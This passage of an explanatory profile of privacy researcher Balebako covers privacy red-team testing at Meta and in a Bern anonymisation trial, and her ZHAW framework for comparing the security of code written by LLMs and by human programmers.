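The 23andMe case fits Balebako's October 2023 definition well because somebody deliberately sought the data. She had told Farber that these tests involve an adversary, unlike checks for a mere mistake or a bad design. Four months later, she used the term more loosely in *Identify Privacy Risks with Red Team Testing for Software*, writing that privacy red teams typically have a broad definition of "adversary", which can include user error, company error and software bugs (Balebako, 2024). She compared these mistakes to own goals in football. For example, a privacy notice may be wrong because the legal team believes that a feature deletes some data when the developers never built the deletion.

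Her longer example was an API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a company's software. One function should accept two pieces of information, but a programmer accidentally adds an optional third, "password". The company's code ignores it, so nobody documents it, and staff who list the company's data by hand miss it too. Other programs can still send passwords, though, and the company logs every request, so passwords build up in an insecure place. The company doesn't know it has them, but to an outsider it seems to be collecting them secretly.

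Balebako suggested a check in three steps:

1. Read what the company has promised users in its privacy policy, notices and settings.
2. Find the part of the software that is supposed to keep the promise.
3. Test whether it does, by capturing the data sent over the network or reading the logs, and compare the result with the promise.

In the API example, the tester would find in the first step that the policy doesn't mention collecting passwords. In the second, the tester would identify the function and its log, and in the third, find passwords in that log. The third step has to include checking the log, or at least sending a request with a made-up password. A tester who only watched ordinary traffic for an hour would miss the fault if no program sent a password during that time.

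Balebako ended the article by telling readers they could now run their own privacy red team test. By her earlier definition, this check is not a red team exercise because it has no motivated attacker or blue team. It is closer to the unit tests she had described to Ahmed, and a company with a young privacy programme could use it. Her advice had changed less than her terminology, as she had already told Farber that most companies should do simpler tests first and had suggested automated code scanning as a possible first step.

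In the article, Balebako recommended using scanning for the second step of the check and said it could make red team exercises more efficient. Privado, which published the article and sponsored Farber's podcast, sells that kind of scanning. The advice is reasonable, because the code that implements a promise is hard to find in a large codebase, but Privado also benefits if more companies think they can run a red team test with its product.

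Other specialists also include honest mistakes in their threat models. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes a framework, Models of Applied Privacy, that counts well-meaning developers as threat actors because they can harm users unintentionally. Still, it helps to distinguish tests for mistakes from tests for deliberate attacks when deciding what to run. A developer who leaves a password in a log isn't trying to get around the company's defences, so checking for that mistake doesn't test whether the defences would stop an attacker.

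### Meta's team and a small trial in Bern

Meta's speakers agree with Balebako on the main points. Renardy's slides include data brokers, stalkers, private investigators and political campaign firms as possible adversaries. According to IT World Canada, Tenaglia said at the 2022 Black Hat security conference that a security red team breaks into a network to reach data, while his team looks for direct access through the product's own screens and APIs.

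Meta uses the term "red team" more broadly than Balebako did in 2023, to cover a team that runs two kinds of operation. In what Renardy calls adversary emulation, the team imitates a real adversary across several products to test the company's defences, which matches Balebako's definition. In a product compromise test, the team tries to find every privacy weakness in one product or feature, which Balebako would call a vulnerability analysis.

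Balebako and Renardy also handle real data differently. Balebako suggested using a database of invented users. Renardy said that security testers usually stop when they come across possible user data, but a privacy team can't, because it is looking for that data. His team therefore agreed on procedures with Meta's lawyers, such as marking its scraping traffic, following rules for fake accounts and scheduling the deletion of what it used. Invented users are safer, but a copy of the system may lack the request limits or monitoring that the team wants to test.

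Balebako told Farber that companies with privacy red teams had not yet agreed on standards. Meta had built some of its own, publishing a catalogue of the methods privacy adversaries use and keeping another of weaknesses in its products. Renardy suggested questions to ask about each finding, including how far the abuse could scale, whether the company has to report it to a regulator, and whether customers would expect the product to behave that way. The answers would be useful in a severity score, but Tenaglia said in 2022 that he did not know the right measures for a privacy red team, and that the usual security measures, such as the time it takes to break in, were not relevant.

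In 2024, Balebako wrote that she had seen these exercises uncover subtle bugs and weaknesses in her five years of running them. She and Meta's speakers mostly explained how to run an exercise, and gave no figures for how often one finds something serious. Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026) do report results from a small trial at the University of Bern, in *Putting Privacy to the Test*. They attacked their own study data before publishing it. The data came from 12 privacy experts they had recruited on a freelancing website.

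At first they only replaced the participants' personal codewords with random numbers. One colleague, acting as the red team, searched the freelancing website for people with unusual characteristics and found the full names of four participants. All four had listed the study as work experience on their public profiles, which confirmed the matches. The colleague could then link them to details they had not published, such as age or education, and to their performance in the study.

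The researcher acting as the blue team grouped countries into larger regions, separated the demographic details from the other answers and published only summaries of them. A second colleague, given hints about what had worked before, then spent about eight hours on the new version. This colleague identified two participants from countries left in the accompanying documents, but could not link either to their answers with certainty. Timestamps and writing style allowed only guesses. The blue team then removed the times and countries, but kept the name of the freelancing website because readers needed it to judge the study.

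The trial covered one small data set, and the attackers belonged to the same research group as the defender. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that red teaming does not find every weakness and depends on how creative and persistent the attackers are. They also said that one person per team is enough, and neither attacker had practical experience of anonymising data. This seems to conflict with Balebako's view that only mature organisations should run a red team, but the Bern group's task was much simpler because it had a fixed set of files and could change them before anyone outside saw them. A company testing a live product also needs people who can detect an attack and engineers who can fix the product, so the maturity of its privacy programme matters.

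### Lotic.ai and privacy in AI

By September 2024, Balebako was also Chief Privacy Officer at Lotic.ai, whose chief executive was William Welser IV, her co-author on the RAND chapter about the United States in 2040. According to Lotic's *Meet the Leadership Team*, the company employed data scientists, psychologists and well-being scientists to build tools that would help people see the power in their own stories. Such tools could hold very personal information.

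She discussed AI that month in *Operationalizing privacy in the age of AI* (2024), an episode of Domino Data Lab's podcast for people who manage data scientists. The episode covered why AI makes privacy more important than ever, and three misconceptions: that nobody cares about privacy, that a privacy policy can fix it, and that it gets in the way of other work. Her doctoral interviews are good evidence against the second misconception, since few of the app developers she interviewed saw any value in privacy policies. The episode notes put the value of privacy at about 5% of annual profit, but the figure is hard to assess because they give no explanation for it.

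Balebako also discussed the benefits and limits of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data while revealing less about individuals. She compared them with data hygiene, the routine work of knowing what data the organisation holds and deleting what it no longer needs. Privacy-enhancing technologies would not help with the passwords in her API example, because the company did not know it had the passwords.

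Public information about her consulting concerns privacy more than AI. Domino Data Lab described it as privacy strategy, coaching and help building a team of privacy advocates. In Data Protection Made Easy's *Bridging the Gap*, she talked about how IT and privacy teams can work together. An undated podcast, Sustainable Compliance's *Are Red Teams the secret weapon for privacy and AI*, has AI in its title, but its notes cover only the general case for finding weaknesses before an attacker does. None of these sources describes a separate responsible AI service. Her published research on the security of large language models came later, at ZHAW.

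It is unclear whether the firm is still active. In an undated description, Sustainable Compliance said she was "now" running it. As of November 2026, her ZHAW page lists neither the firm nor Lotic.ai, and the most recent previous employer it lists is Google.

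## Teaching and AI security research at ZHAW, to 2026

Balebako works at the ZHAW School of Engineering in Winterthur. According to ZHAW, she teaches information security and works on privacy engineering, secure AI and the evaluation of code written by large language models. Her ZHAW page lists no start date. She finished her certificate in AI engineering in June 2025 and was probably at ZHAW by late that year, when she and Jasmine Egli did the research for one of her four 2026 papers.

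### Why studies of AI-written code disagree

As a doctoral student, Balebako asked app developers how they protected users' data. Developers now get some of their code from LLMs. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites a 2024 Stack Overflow survey in which 76.7% of professional developers used AI tools or planned to. Researchers disagree about whether this makes software less secure. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, but their participants were novices working on low-level operations in C, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

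Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 requests for Python code to each of seven tools: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Google Gemini, Perplexity AI, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. All seven produced code with vulnerabilities, most of them of critical or high severity. The severity result follows largely from the weaknesses the researchers chose to look for, because the requests came from a data set designed to bring out 12 common weaknesses, 11 of which were critical or high on the researchers' scale. They did not test human programmers, who might have made the same mistakes.

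Studies that do compare people with LLMs have other problems. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, Egli and Balebako (2026) examined three of these studies. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 samples, but gave the LLMs a description and a function outline taken from the finished human code, so the LLMs started with a different task from the original programmers. Molison and colleagues gave some LLMs worked examples or extra training, but gave the people nothing equivalent. Licorish and colleagues gave both the same instructions for 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human code.

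Egli and Balebako wanted a "species-fair" comparison, a term they took from Firestone's work on comparing human and machine performance. In such a comparison, people and machines work under equivalent constraints, so that a difference in results reflects a difference in ability. Egli and Balebako proposed a common procedure for people working alone, LLMs working alone, and people working with an LLM.

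### How the framework works

The framework is a set of Python programs that anyone can download. It takes each piece of code through four steps:

1. **Set the exercise.** The researcher stores the instructions as a text file with a version history, and gives people and LLMs the same wording.
2. **Collect the code.** For an LLM, the framework fixes settings such as the maximum length of the answer. It logs the model, the settings, the answer, the time it arrived, how long it took and why it ended.
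3. **Run the code.** Each program runs in its own container, a sealed-off environment with the same software every time. The framework records what the program prints, any error messages and how long it runs. The container also protects the researcher's computer if the code is malicious.
4. **Analyse the code.** Programs that give the right answer go on to automatic checks of their clarity and security.

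All the records go into one database, so another researcher can trace a result to the exact instructions and settings that produced it. The LLMs never receive their results, so they can't learn from one attempt to the next.

The third step, dynamic analysis, runs the code, but here it tests only whether the program prints the expected answer. An example from Morkonda and colleagues shows why this is not enough. They asked for a function that takes a picture's name from a web address and returns the file. Gemini's version accepted any name, so a visitor could type a path to a different folder and receive a private system file. The watsonx version used a ready-made function that stays inside the picture folder. Both could return the right picture for an ordinary request, so a test of the output would not tell them apart.

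The fourth step is static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Egli and Balebako used Ruff, a free tool with more than 800 rules, and let researchers switch on the security rules that suit an exercise. Ruff warns about flaws that a program could have and still print the right answer, including passwords written into the code, outdated methods of scrambling data, and random numbers that an attacker could predict.

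The framework also measures the length of each function and the code's cyclomatic complexity, both of which earlier research has linked to security flaws. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code. A function with no decisions has one path, and a single "if" adds a second. Code with many paths is harder to understand, so mistakes are easier to miss.

Egli and Balebako preferred Ruff to human reviewers or an LLM acting as judge because it gives the same result every time. Morkonda and colleagues had to use GPT-4o, which was also one of the seven tools under test, to look for six of their 12 weaknesses because their static analysis tool had found no instances of them. But Ruff can still miss the same problems every time, because static analysis doesn't catch those that depend on what a program is for or that appear only when it runs. Egli and Balebako suggested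 adding fuzzing, which means running a program with many different inputs to see whether it fails. Without something like that, the framework can count suspicious patterns but doesn't try to break into a program the way Balebako's red teams would.

### Trying it out

To test the procedure, Egli and Balebako gave 13 programming exercises to five OpenAI models: the older GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, the newer GPT-5.1, and the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Some exercises were puzzles from the programming challenge Advent of Code, and others concerned security, such as writing a password generator. The researchers gave each model each exercise 60 times, making 3,900 requests for about $10. They could run 3,832 of the answers, and 2,615 gave the correct result, or 67% of all requests.

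Many failures had little to do with programming skill. Some models gave the answer to a puzzle instead of writing a program to solve it. Others wrote programs that tried to open a nonexistent file or waited for user input. Egli and Balebako thought people would understand from the context that they had to write code, while an LLM might need to be told. This is a problem for the framework because it relies on identical instructions, which people and LLMs may interpret differently. Extra instructions could solve the problem, but they might also give the LLM more help than the person gets or make the exercise harder for people to read.

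GPT-4.1 was correct almost every time. The newer GPT-5 models varied more, although GPT-5.1 did better than the two smaller ones. To find out whether the exercise or the model mattered more, the researchers fitted an equation of this form, in which p is the probability that a program is correct:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + exercise effect + model effect

They then removed each effect in turn and measured how much worse the equation fitted the data. Deviance, a measure of poor fit, rose by 1,693.59 without the exercise effect and by 397.81 without the model effect. They concluded that the choice of exercise influenced correctness more than the choice of model.

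The gap is smaller than it looks, because the equation had 12 parameters for the 13 exercises and only four for the five models. The rise per parameter was about 141 for exercises and 99 for models. The 60 repetitions also contain less information than 60 separate programmers would provide. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much an LLM's answers vary, to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible, so many of the 60 programs were probably alike. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any study that draws broad conclusions from a few exercises.

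Ruff found too few security problems for a statistical comparison. Different models seemed to make similar mistakes on the same exercise, and the human code seemed to share them. The exercises may explain some of this, since anyone writing a short program to check passwords might put a sample password in the code, which Ruff can flag even if the program will never protect a real account. One exercise, a checker for leaked passwords, called for a connection to an outside web service, although the framework is meant to exclude tasks that depend on one.

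The study provides little evidence about human programmers because Egli and Balebako recruited none. They used published solutions, one for each security exercise and about five high-ranking ones for each Advent of Code puzzle where they could choose. All of these solutions worked, but they were selected for their quality, so comparing them with the models' 67% would be unfair. The human code was generally less complex, averaging 2.9 paths per function compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o mini and 5.2 for GPT-5 mini. But these averages include only correct programs, and some models never solved certain exercises, so each average may cover a different mix of easy and hard tasks.

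Egli and Balebako also did not test people working with an LLM. The paper therefore offers a method and a trial of it, and they said they were not declaring either side "better". They did the work in late 2025 and warned that models were improving quickly, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the method.

The trial is most useful for planning a larger study. At a success rate of 67%, a researcher who wants 60 working programs has to request about 90, and if a model never solves an exercise, requesting more programs won't help. Discovering this in a $10 trial is much cheaper than discovering it after recruiting developers, who are hard to find for research. Balebako had given similar advice after testing the NTIA's app notice.

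### Security advice for small firms

Balebako also co-wrote *Towards an Automated Security Consultant* (2026), a conference paper led by Louie Wolf, a research assistant in her group. Wolf's ZHAW page also lists him as a contributor to an October 2025 presentation on an AI-based consultant for small and medium-sized firms. Ariane Trammell, who heads information security research at ZHAW, and Maurice Amon presented that project in Bern.

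Small firms are easy targets because they have little money for security and often no specialist. Swiss Cyber Storm's *Towards an AI-based Security Consultant for SMEs* describes a design in which a software scan of a firm's computer systems and a questionnaire filled in by the firm would be used to build a "digital twin", a detailed model of the firm. An LLM would use this model to assess the risks and suggest protective measures, with instructions simple enough for inexperienced staff to follow.

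The LLM would run locally, which would presumably keep a description of the firm's weaknesses away from an outside AI company. Wrong advice is the greater problem, because the firms that most need such a tool are the least able to spot its mistakes. A human consultant can be wrong too, but a firm can ask the consultant to come back and fix the problem. The 2025 description covers what the team was building but includes no test results, so it doesn't show that the advice would make a firm safer.

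### People, languages and public statements

Balebako trained in usable privacy, and one of her 2026 papers brings that field's concerns to AI security. *The State of Human (Un)centered AI Security Research*, written with L. Willi, is about the place of people in AI security research. It appeared on August 23, 2026 at a workshop of the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), where she had published her study of phone users in 2013. According to SOUPS's *HATS Workshop* (2026), the workshop's organisers worried that human oversight of security decisions was eroding as AI systems acted more independently. They invited position papers of two to four pages.

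With C. Lampart and R. Montero, Balebako also studied how well the safeguards of small, downloadable LLMs resist attacks in less common languages.

Her ZHAW page lists two German-language media pieces, one headlined "Dein Saugroboter könnte dich ausspionieren – und das unbemerkt" ("Your robot vacuum could be spying on you, without you noticing"). Smart home devices were one reason she and Schaub developed the framework for privacy notices they published in 2015.

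The other headline is "Warum das Vertrauen in KI problematisch ist" ("Why trust in AI is problematic"). Research on programming gives one reason for concern. Morkonda and colleagues, citing Perry's experiment, reported that developers had more confidence in the security of AI-generated code than in their own. A developer who feels that way may check the AI's code less carefully and so be more likely to miss a mistake such as the one in Gemini's picture function.
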